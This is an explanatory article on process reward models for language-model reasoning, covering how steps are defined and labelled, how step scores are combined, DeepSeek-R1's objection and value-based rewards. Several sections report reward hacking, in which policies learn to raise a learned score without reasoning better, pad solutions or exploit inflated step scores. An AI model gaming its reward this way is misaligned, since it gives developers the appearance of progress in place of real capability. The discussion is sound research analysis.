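# Whether the difficulty of defining steps undermines process reward models

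## Process reward models and why they need steps

A process reward model scores each part of a language model's reasoning, while a conventional reward model gives the finished response a single score. Developers use the part-by-part scores mainly to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to train the language model that writes the attempts. The method began in mathematics, where a reader can check a solution's answer and read its working. It has since spread, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions for program code, images, robotics and software agents.

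In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the reasoning is called the policy. The policy writes many responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward text more likely. An outcome reward is a single number for the whole response, usually 1 if the final answer matches a known answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward model produces one number per step, and a step is the stretch of reasoning that receives one score. This definition doesn't specify how long a step should be.

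### A right answer from a wrong step

Take a small problem. A tank holds 64 litres and has 16 litres of water in it. What percentage of the tank is empty? Suppose the policy writes:

1. The water fills 16/64 of the tank.
2. Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 below: 16/64 = 1/4.
3. So 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 of the tank is empty.
4. 3/4 is 75%, so the answer is 75%.

The solution's answer is right, but step 2 is invalid. Striking out a digit that two numbers share happens to work for 16/64, but it also turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks, so training on it makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the trick. A process reward model can give step 2 a low score without penalizing step 1.

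Real models sometimes reach correct answers through wrong steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution in which a model correctly concludes that a man uses 12 face masks every two days because "there are 2 days in a day". This happens more often on harder problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians checked solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

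### From steps to scores

Write the steps of a solution as $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The score of step $k$ is

$$r_k = f(\text{problem}, s_1, \dots, s_k),$$

usually a number between 0 and 1. The function $f$ takes in everything up to the end of step $k$ and nothing after it. To build $f$, developers typically start from an ordinary language model, swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a number, and read off that number at the last word or symbol of each step. (Some later models, called generative verifiers, write out a critique before they give the score.) Training needs a label $y_k$ for every step, often 1 for good and 0 for bad, and reduces the loss

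$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\, y_k \log r_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k) \,\right],$$

which is small when the scores lie close to the labels. The index $k$ does a lot of quiet work in both formulas. Before training can start, somebody has to have cut the solution, because each label belongs to one piece and the model's score comes at the end of that piece.

The labels come mostly from people or from sampling. Uesato and colleagues used human annotators, who read each solution next to a reference answer and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone before the right solution was reachable. Every earlier step was labeled "correct", and that step and every later one "incorrect". The tank solution would get 1, 0, 0, 0, although steps 3 and 4 add no mistake of their own. Zheng and colleagues explain that steps after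 an error are hard to label because a step can follow validly from a false premise, which leaves its own correctness open to debate.

The study covered 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems, and its result was more mixed than its reputation suggests. A policy trained to imitate worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one trained on final answers alone did about as well, at 23.5%. But among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the imitating policy's contained a flawed step, compared with 19.8% of the other's. When Uesato and colleagues used a process reward model to choose among the imitating policy's solutions, the share of correct answers with a flawed step fell to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on final answers reduced it to 4.4%, and its predictions for individual steps agreed more often with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They warn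 that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Training the reward model on steps clearly beat training it on outcomes, and their best system solved 78% of a representative subset of the problems. They also released their roughly 800,000 human labels as the PRM800K dataset, which researchers have used to train many later process reward models.

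Labels on that scale require a great deal of skilled labour. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts, so nobody has to read the steps. A rollout is a completion that a language model samples from a given point in a solution. *Math-Shepherd* sampled eight from the end of each step and checked whether each one reached the correct answer. The step's label can be "hard", meaning 1 if any rollout reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, or "soft", meaning the fraction that reach it.

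### Correct, or likely to succeed?

The two sources of labels measure different things. A correctness label records whether a step is itself free of error, while a value label estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer from that point on. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between evaluating the current step and predicting how the solution will turn out.

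Step 2 of the tank solution has a correctness label of 0 but a value label close to 1. Once the text says that 16/64 equals 1/4, which is true, almost any model will go on to reach 75%. Conversely, a correct opening step on a hard problem may get a value label of 0 because the model that writes the rollouts is too weak to complete the solution. A value label therefore depends on which model completes the solution, unlike a correctness label.

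On easy problems, labels estimated from rollouts often match human labels. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and found that hard labels from four rollouts agreed with theirs in up to 86% of cases. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to false positives, because given enough tries, some completion will reach the right answer even from a bad step.

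*LeanPRM* (2026) reports that people and sampled continuations were still the main sources of step labels in October 2026. It instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

### Turning many scores into one

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number, usually by taking their minimum, product or sum. Suppose a model trained on correctness labels gives the steps of the tank solution scores of 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95. Suppose also that a sound alternative, which divides the top and bottom of the fraction by 16, gets 0.95, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96.

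| | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank solution with the false cancellation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.93 |
| Sound rival | 0.92 | 0.79 | 3.77 |

All three rules rank the sound solution higher here, but their rankings diverge when the number of steps changes. If a harmless sentence is added to the bad solution as a fifth step, with a score of 0.95, its sum rises to 3.88, above the sound solution's. The product penalizes length instead. Twenty decent steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36, so a long solution scores lower than a short one of equal quality. The minimum is the least sensitive to padding, since an extra good step leaves it unchanged.

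With value labels, each step's score is already a forecast for the whole solution. These forecasts overlap, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues argue for using only the last step's score instead. In their tests, this worked clearly better than the minimum or the product of the scores for models trained on rollouts, but worse for models trained on judgments by people or a language-model judge.

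### What the scores are for

The usual way to choose among finished answers is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B, a large open model, for each of 500 MATH problems. Taking the most common answer gave 45.4% accuracy, and using an outcome reward model gave 45.3%. Their process reward model, which scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, gave 47.0%.

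In reinforcement learning with a process reward model, the policy receives a reward at the end of every step, which gives the algorithm more information than a single reward at the end of a long response. *Math-Shepherd* used this method to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when training with an outcome reward model. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for the outcome reward model.

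Here the sum comes in. Standard reinforcement learning credits a choice at step $t$ with all the rewards that follow it,

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i,$$

where $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the version for language models: each word or fragment of a word gets credit for the sum of the rewards, put on a common scale, of the steps that end at or after it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that this is at odds with the other use. Developers commonly select answers by their weakest step and then train policies on the total, so the paper proposes the minimum for training as well.

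Neither use directly shows whether a model can find a mistake. Best-of-N checks only the final answer of the top-scored solution, so a scorer that is good at recognizing right answers could do well while missing every wrong step, such as a false cancellation. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test the ability itself. It holds 3,400 solutions, and the task is to identify the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. A process reward model does this with a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, counts the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error.

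If $a$ is a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ its accuracy on sound ones, its ProcessBench score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A judge that approves every solution has $b = 100\%$ and $a = 0$, so it scores zero. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K found the first error in 53.1% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and recognised 95.3% of the sound ones, for a score of 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the two accuracies were 29.8% and 86.1%, and the score fell to 44.3.

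### Where the steps came from

Early work took care over labels but gave little attention to segmentation, the rule that decides where steps begin and end. It mostly had the policy write one step per line and split the text at the line breaks. Uesato and colleagues treat a solution as a series of lines, the last of which gives the answer. Zhang and colleagues split at blank lines. Segmentation in effect followed formatting habits. Relying on these habits is a reasonable bet for school mathematics, since worked solutions tend to fall into short lines with one calculation each, and a policy that has learned from such solutions will write the same way.

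Line breaks were an unreliable guide to steps in ProcessBench, the best-known test of step-level judgment, because its solutions came from twelve different models. Some models put in so many breaks that a single step was not a complete thought, while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. Human annotators could hardly apply one standard to both. So Zheng and colleagues removed every line break and used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new ones at sensible places. The benchmark's steps therefore depend on where one model divided the text.

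*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines a step as "the smallest unit of operation in a reasoning process", such as a single calculation or a single logical deduction. Two careful people could apply this definition and still divide even the tank solution into different steps. Step 4 converts a fraction and also states the answer. Dividing 16 and 64 by 16 might be one operation, or it might be two, finding the common factor and then dividing by it.

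Steps may be harder to define when a solution isn't already written as a few separate lines. A reasoning model, which is trained to think at length before it answers, may write many pages in which it tries an approach, doubts it, goes back and starts again. Much reasoning outside mathematics isn't set out in lines of working at all. In 2025, DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, listed the difficulty of defining steps first among its reasons for being disappointed with process reward models.

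## DeepSeek's objection and other reports from training runs

DeepSeek's case against process reward models is a single paragraph under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts" near the end of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had used reinforcement learning to train a large language model on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The first version, R1-Zero, received rewards only for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

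### The paragraph and its conclusion

DeepSeek objected that a fine-grained step is hard to define explicitly in general reasoning. It also found it hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels made by models may be unsatisfactory and labelling by hand doesn't scale. Finally, it said that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to raise its score without reasoning any better. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole training procedure.

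DeepSeek still calls process reward models reasonable, and says that they are good at reranking a model's answers and can assist guided search, in which scores decide which partial solutions to continue. Before describing its failures, it warns that they don't mean these approaches are incapable of producing effective reasoning models. It concludes that the advantages of process reward models were limited compared with the extra computation they required in its own large-scale reinforcement learning experiments.

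An expanded version of the paper, posted in January 2026, repeats the paragraph unchanged. Its long supplements cover safety tests, training costs and much else, but not how DeepSeek cut reasoning into steps, where the labels came from or how accurate the resulting reward models were. Neither version compares a run that used a process reward with an otherwise identical run that didn't. DeepSeek dates its failed attempts to the early stages of the project. According to the supplements, in the initial phase it tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which "consistently failed" to make meaningful progress on AIME problems. DeepSeek doesn't say which models it used for the process reward trials, but if it used these, the trials took place where other training was failing too.

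Later summaries make the passage sound more conclusive. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) states that the overhead of process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning "outweighs its benefits in practical experiments", which presents one company's experience as a general finding. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) says that DeepSeek dropped the models because of the three limitations, but omits the comparison of benefits with overhead.

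### Why an answer check was hard to beat

DeepSeek could do without steps because of how its algorithm assigns credit. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the policy write a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares them with one another. If response $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its credit is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

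and every word in the response shares that credit. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses per question. Suppose 4 of them are correct and the format rewards are all equal. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A bad step inside a correct response gets +1.73 like everything around it. Over millions of responses much of this error can wash out, as long as bad steps turn up more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

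A process reward has most to offer when outcome rewards can't separate the responses. If all 16 responses are wrong, their rewards are equal and none of them gets any credit, whereas step scores could still favour the response that got furthest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, also notes that an accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, and that scoring each step is one way to spread the scores out.

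R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates on 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, a limit that DeepSeek doubled late in training. A process reward model would have had to read every response, whereas comparing a final number with an answer key takes almost no computation.

### The argument laid out

DeepSeek's reasoning can be written as four premises and a conclusion. The fourth premise comes from elsewhere in the paper, not from the paragraph itself.

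1. Scoring the parts of a solution requires a definition of a step, and a fine-grained definition is hard to give for general reasoning.
2. Even with the steps settled, good labels for them are hard to get in large numbers.
3. A policy trained against a learned scorer will exploit it, and retraining the scorer is expensive.
4. Checking final answers by rule avoids all of this and already works well.
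5. So in large-scale reinforcement learning, a process reward model adds too little to repay its cost.

The third and fourth premises could almost support the conclusion on their own, and neither has anything to do with steps. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek explains that it did not use learned reward models, whether outcome or process, for reasoning tasks because both kinds are susceptible to reward hacking at scale. The hacking it documents in a supplement occurred with a preference-based reward for general requests, which also involves no steps. DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final stage of training. Researchers have since studied label errors and reward hacking directly, as rival explanations for the failures of process rewards.

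The importance of the first premise depends on how strongly it is read. On a weak reading, steps are awkward to define because somebody has to choose a rule, the choice is partly arbitrary, and a poor choice adds noise and work. Segmentation is then one more engineering problem. On a strong reading, no usable definition exists outside subjects where reasoning divides neatly into steps. Process rewards then could not scale, however good the labels or large the budget, which would rule out the method.

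DeepSeek's wording ("challenging", "may hinder") supports the weak reading, and its concessions are hard to reconcile with the strong one. Reranking also needs steps, so it should fail too if no usable definition existed. The paper's next paragraph also counts against the strong reading. It describes a failed trial of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many branching continuations of a partial solution. The search required steps too, and DeepSeek got them by prompting the model to mark them with tags. DeepSeek attributes the failure to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a model to judge partial solutions, and doesn't list the tags as a problem.

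However, a step definition could be good enough for reranking and still too loose for training. Reranking is less demanding for a scorer because the answers are already finished and the policy isn't adapting to the scores. In training, the policy could adapt over thousands of updates to exploit the definition, for example by writing many small steps if they earn more than a few large ones. This claim is narrower than the strong reading, and DeepSeek doesn't report the experiment that would test it, which is to change only where the steps are divided while keeping the labels, scorer and policy fixed.

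The words "general reasoning" give another reason to question how much the first premise contributed to DeepSeek's conclusion. R1's reasoning tasks came largely from mathematics, code and logic, where steps are easiest to define. If process rewards disappointed DeepSeek on those tasks, the reason can't be that steps are vague in legal or historical argument. A more likely reason is the form of R1's reasoning, which is long and revisits earlier steps even in mathematics.

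### An earlier result from the same company

A year before R1, *DeepSeekMath* reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained by GRPO, did better on both benchmarks with a process reward than with an outcome reward. In a separate experiment on a larger model, DeepSeek retrained the reward model as the policy changed, mixing in 10% of older data, and accuracy improved, mainly in the first round. DeepSeek had therefore already used this remedy successfully before it listed retraining as a drawback of process reward models.

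The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. In 2024 the outcome reward came from a trained model, so the process reward was competing with another learned scorer. In R1 its competitor was an exact check of the answer, which is cheaper and harder to fool. The responses had also grown. DeepSeek capped them at 1,024 tokens in its main 2024 run, a sixty-fourth of R1-Zero's eventual limit, and a solution that short seldom has room for false starts. Doubts about labels were present from the beginning, since *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels in OpenAI's PRM800K at about 20%. (DeepSeek came back to supervising reasoning in late 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, whose judge grades a proof as a whole.)

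"Scale" has also meant two things in this dispute. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which DeepSeek cites, concludes that process supervision beats outcome supervision when scaled up, and it attributes the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found to their small number of step labels. Scale there is the amount of data used to train a reward model, which then picks among finished solutions, whereas DeepSeek meant the size of a reinforcement learning run. A method can win when the reward model has more training data and still not be worth using in a large reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek also judged its reasoning models mainly by their final answers, while the clearest gain that Uesato and colleagues found was in the reasoning behind correct answers.

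### Reports from other developers

A developer's account of its own training run can show that a method works under some conditions, or that one capable team couldn't make it worthwhile. It can't isolate the cause of either result, because teams differ in their data, labels, algorithms and model sizes. DeepSeek's account of its failure is valuable because teams tend not to publish failures, but nobody knows how many similar trials took place elsewhere or how they ended.

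The most detailed report of a failure comes from Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two families of artificial puzzles. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons. For instance, if a soup costs 6 dollars, two salads cost 4 dollars more than one soup, and three pies cost 2 dollars more than two salads, then a salad costs 5 dollars and a pie costs 4. The other family uses chains of logical implications. In half the puzzles, a change to the premises makes the answer impossible to derive, and the model should recognize this.

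An appendix lists the process rewards that the team tried. They split the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, at line breaks and at explicit tags that the model wrote around each one. They scored the steps with a language-model judge, a rule that compared intermediate values with the true ones, and heuristics based on entropy, a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next word. They also varied how they combined the process reward with the reward for the final answer. None of these variations gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either kind of puzzle. The appendix gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell whether some versions came close to working.

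The team tried several definitions of a step and all of them failed, but difficulty in locating the steps doesn't explain the failure on the price puzzles. Those puzzles had an unusually clear definition of a step. The instructions told the model to derive the price of exactly one new dish in each tagged step, and a program could check each price. The failures therefore support DeepSeek's objection less strongly than they first appear to.

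The models may have been too weak. Before training, their accuracy on solvable price puzzles fell almost to zero once the chain was longer than six links, and Liu and colleagues found that GRPO with ordinary outcome rewards struggled as well. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of five sampled responses did work, since it guaranteed that every group contained a correct solution to imitate. The rewards may also have been flawed. The puzzles include irrelevant dishes, so a policy could earn credit for correct prices that bring it no closer to the answer. Liu and colleagues stress that each plausible reward they found suited only one of the two kinds of puzzle. This is closer to DeepSeek's worry about general reasoning, although it concerns what to reward in a step more than where the step ends.

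By contrast, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which also used artificial problems, found that process rewards reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more faithful to the correct procedure. It builds its tasks from explicit elementary operations whose dependencies are known. Steps were well defined both here and in the project where process rewards failed, so a clear definition evidently isn't enough to make process rewards work, and the lack of one can't explain that failure.

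*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a success outside artificial puzzles, with agents that analyse data. Training with process rewards brought accuracy to 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, beating outcome-only training on both benchmarks. With outcome rewards only, the policy's entropy dropped to about 0.12 after 200 updates and its reward stopped rising. With process rewards, the entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept climbing, which suggests the agent was still trying different approaches. This is one of the better counterexamples to DeepSeek's pessimism, though it comes from a specialized kind of task.

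*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) provides evidence for the other side, and for the third premise in particular. It describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the scores of existing process reward models, with no access to correct answers. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 updates. Two fell from about 52.8% accuracy to 2.2% and 0.0%. The third, which used the reward model from *Stop Summation*, rose from 53.1% to 55.2% in its first 20 updates, then fell to 0.0% by about the fortieth. This is a drastic version of what DeepSeek called inevitable, but the setting was harsher than R1's, where an answer check was available to constrain a learned reward.

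*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* accepts DeepSeek's first premise, that a fine-grained step is difficult to define for models that reason at length, but still scores unfinished reasoning. It uses a small model, trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces, to estimate at any token how promising the solution is. These estimates guide a search that proceeds in blocks of text. With a final weighted vote, the search made better use of extra computation than majority voting or best-of-N. This shows that reasoning can be judged before it is finished even when steps are hard to define. However, the scores were used to search for answers, where DeepSeek had already conceded that they help, so the result leaves open whether they also help in training.

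Many developers avoid process reward models for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of defining steps. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented a competitive reasoning model in the same month as R1 and also trained it without them, to keep the method simple. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training problem in its reinforcement learning stage came with a programmatic check, so the developers didn't need to train a reward model whose noise might swamp the learning signal. That is equally a reason to avoid a learned outcome reward. These choices show that answer checks are attractive wherever they exist, but provide little evidence about whether reasoning can be divided into steps.

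The closest thing to a success with process rewards at R1's scale used a simpler kind. MiniMax's *Forge*, the company's account of how it trained its M2.5 model, describes training that handled millions of samples a day, with agents' working contexts reaching 200,000 tokens. Attributing a final success or failure to particular actions among thousands is statistically fragile, so the developers added rewards for intermediate behaviour, such as penalties for mixing languages and for specific errors in calling tools. MiniMax reports no comparison with a run without these penalties, so their contribution is unknown. But detecting a malformed tool call with a rule doesn't require deciding where one thought ends and another begins. DeepSeek similarly tried to stop R1 from switching languages by rewarding the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, and accepted a slight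 loss of performance. That reward supervises the reasoning process, but it applies to the whole trace and doesn't require dividing it into steps.

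## Which kinds of process reward depend on where the steps are cut

DeepSeek's first premise is about process rewards in general, but some kinds need well-defined steps much more than others. A reward for correct steps needs steps that can be correct or incorrect. A reward based on the chance of eventual success needs only points in the text where that chance can be estimated, and under some rules the total reward is the same wherever those points are.

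### A unit or a point

Step 2 of the tank solution reads "Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 below: 16/64 = 1/4." As a whole, it gets a correctness label of 0. If we cut it at the colon, the first piece is an instruction, which is bad advice but not exactly false, and the second is a true equation. An annotator who checks whether each piece is true might then pass both. If we cut it at the equals sign instead, the text before the sign makes no complete claim, so there is nothing to label there.

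Cutting steps too coarsely does less damage. If a merged step counts as wrong whenever any part of it is wrong, a flawed solution still gets at least one 0, but the labels locate the error less precisely. If steps 1 and 2 of the tank solution were merged, for example, the valid first step would get no credit.

A value label, by contrast, can be assigned to a fragment. Let $V$ be the probability that a given model, continuing from the text so far, reaches the correct answer. $V$ is defined after every token, even in the middle of a sentence, because a model can continue from anywhere. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this fact. The method divides a response into segments "without requiring semantic completeness", runs rollouts from the boundaries, and credits each segment with the change in estimated value from its start to its end.

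### Adding up the changes

Suppose a developer cuts a solution into $K$ steps. Let $V_0$ be the value before the first step and $V_k$ the value after step $k$, and let each step's reward be the change it brings, $r_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_K - V_{K-1}) = V_K - V_0.$$

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel in a telescoping sum. The total depends only on the question and the finished answer, so moving, adding or removing step boundaries between them can't change it.

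In this example, a solution's value starts at 0.50 and goes to 0.75, then 0.25, then 1.00 over three steps. The second step is bad, and the third makes up for it. The table compares this version with one that merges the last two steps.

| | Three steps | Last two merged |
|---|---|---|
| Values after each step | 0.75, 0.25, 1.00 | 0.75, 1.00 |
| Changes in value | +0.25, −0.50, +0.75 | +0.25, +0.25 |
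| Sum of the changes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest value | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sum of the values | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Last value | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The changes have the same sum with the coarser cut, but the bad step no longer appears separately. Under the method of Guo and colleagues, that step's tokens would get −0.50 with the finer cut and +0.25 with the coarser one.

This looks worse than it is, because it describes a single lucky sample. From a value of 0.25, three continuations in four fail. When they do, the merged segment ends at 0 and earns −0.75. On average, then, the tokens of the bad step receive

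$$0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times (-0.75) = -0.50,$$

which is just what the finer cut gave them. If the values are exact and describe the policy's own chances, a coarse cut doesn't mislead training on average. It makes the credit noisier, so the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing.

The telescoping sum is a case of a result that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, that a reward can include changes in any function of the current state without altering which policy is best. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to models that call tools, proves it briefly by showing that the added terms telescope to a constant the policy can't influence, provided the function is zero once the episode has ended. In the derivation above, $V_K$ is the outcome, 1 or 0, so the total is the outcome reward minus a constant for the question. Two solutions to the same question therefore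 rank as they would under an outcome reward, and any benefit has to come from how the credit is spread within each solution.

The cancellation also works for scores that aren't probabilities of success. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for the quality of the thinking and sets the score of the question alone to zero, so the step rewards add up to the score of the complete response.

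In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a process reward should measure progress of this kind rather than mathematical correctness, since a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer. They also point out that if the values come from the policy's own continuations, the expected training update is the same as with outcome rewards alone, so they estimate values with a different model, the "prover". The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One that can finish the problem from anywhere would give a good step and a useless one the same score. With suitable provers, training was five to six times as sample-efficient as with an outcome reward model, and accuracy rose by more than 6%.

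Guo and colleagues used the policy's own values and still beat GRPO and another standard algorithm by 6 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K. The likely reason is that rollouts at every boundary give less noisy credit than one final result, even when the updates agree on average. With a separate prover, the averaging argument above no longer holds exactly, because the prover's chances of success differ from the policy's. The total still telescopes, but the cut can affect the update each token receives, even on average.

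### Rules that bring the cut back

The table's other rows show how easily a developer can lose this invariance. The lowest value rises from 0.25 to 0.75 when the last two steps merge, so a best-of-N system that ranks solutions by their weakest step would score the same text much higher. The last value, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for models trained on rollouts, doesn't change.

Cheng and colleagues chose the minimum for training in *Stop Summation* because, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adding up imperfect step scores accumulates their errors and lets the policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores. Their method puts most of the weight on the lowest-scored step, which protects against inflated scores elsewhere in the solution but makes the result depend more on whether that step is self-contained.

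Summing the values instead of their changes is worse, because padding raises the total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this reward can also lead to the wrong policy. In their counterexample, the policy that maximizes it scores at least 1/3 below the best achievable result, with total reward ranging from 0 to 1. They also prove that rewarding the change in value avoids this problem, whichever policy's values the developer uses. *Math-Shepherd* and similar earlier methods used the values directly.

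The product of step scores also depends on where the steps are cut, unless the scorer gives half a step a different score from a whole one. Three steps that score 0.9 each multiply to 0.73, but if the same text is cut into six pieces that also score 0.9 each, the product is 0.53. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) models $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning first becomes unrecoverable at step $t$, given that it was still recoverable before. The product of the terms $1 - h(t)$ is then the probability that the reasoning never becomes unrecoverable. If a whole step has a 0.9 chance of staying recoverable, the chances for its two halves must multiply to 0.9, which makes them about 0.95 each if they are equal, and six such halves again give 0.73. Exact probabilities always follow this rule, but a trained model's estimates may not, especially on pieces much shorter than those in its training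 data.

Sometimes developers break the invariance on purpose. *SHAPE* (2026) starts from changes in value but discounts the value at the end of each segment, with a larger discount for longer segments to discourage verbose reasoning. The terms then no longer cancel. With a flat discount of 0.9 per segment, for example, the rewards in the table would add up to 0.30 for three steps and 0.325 for two. *SHAPE* also needs a reference length, which its developers set by hand to match the expected size of a reasoning step, so the reward still depends on a decision about step size.

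### An outcome reward as a process reward with one step

The coarsest option is to leave the response whole, so that $K = 1$. The only reward is then $V_1 - V_0$, the outcome minus a constant. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines a process reward model as any function that divides a response into consecutive pieces and assigns a number to each, so an outcome reward model is a trivial example with one piece.

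Their main result is that GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, implicitly assigns process rewards even when it receives only outcome rewards. When several sampled responses begin with the same tokens, each contributes its own credit to that shared beginning, which in effect receives the average credit of all the responses that continue from it. This average is a rollout estimate of the beginning's value. The steps end wherever the samples diverge, so nobody has to choose the boundaries.

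Suppose six responses receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth open with the same three tokens. The average reward is 0.42 for the whole group but 0.33 for those three. The shared opening therefore gets a normalized reward of about −0.22, so training makes it less likely, even though the best response in the group starts with it.

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO's objective equals one with explicit step rewards of this kind, assuming the algorithm makes one update per batch of samples and weights all tokens in a group equally. The original version of GRPO first averages over each response, which gives tokens in shorter responses more weight, so the exact equality doesn't cover it.

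The result is trivial unless some of the sampled responses begin the same way. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six responses, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained some responses that shared a longer opening than the group as a whole. This is a weak test, because the opening need only be slightly longer, but the overlaps grew longer and more complex during training. The analysis also exposed a flaw in how shared openings are weighted. Each one counts once for every response that contains it, so a common opening with a poor average reward is penalized several times. Dividing by that count improved 15 of 20 benchmark results.

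In this formal sense, DeepSeek may already have been using process rewards. That doesn't answer its objection, which was about judging the content of reasoning. GRPO treats two responses that make the same false cancellation in different words as having nothing in common, and once a response has separated from the others, every later token gets the same credit. The theorem does show that "process" and "outcome" are two ends of a scale, and that comparing samples makes training slightly more process-based without anyone defining a step.

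### What it costs to see only outcomes

If a learner could recover step rewards from outcomes alone, the difficulty of defining steps for annotators would matter much less. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues concerns how much extra data this takes. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, each $H$ steps long, written by a reference policy. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the sum for each trajectory. It also has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one, and picks the candidate $\hat r$ whose sums best fit the totals it has seen. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

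$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same quantity computed with the fitted rewards, and $\lesssim$ means that the inequality holds up to a constant. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than the reference policy to reach any particular state and take a particular action there. The learner can use $\hat r$ in place of the missing step rewards and run an ordinary algorithm that requires them, but this introduces the extra error.

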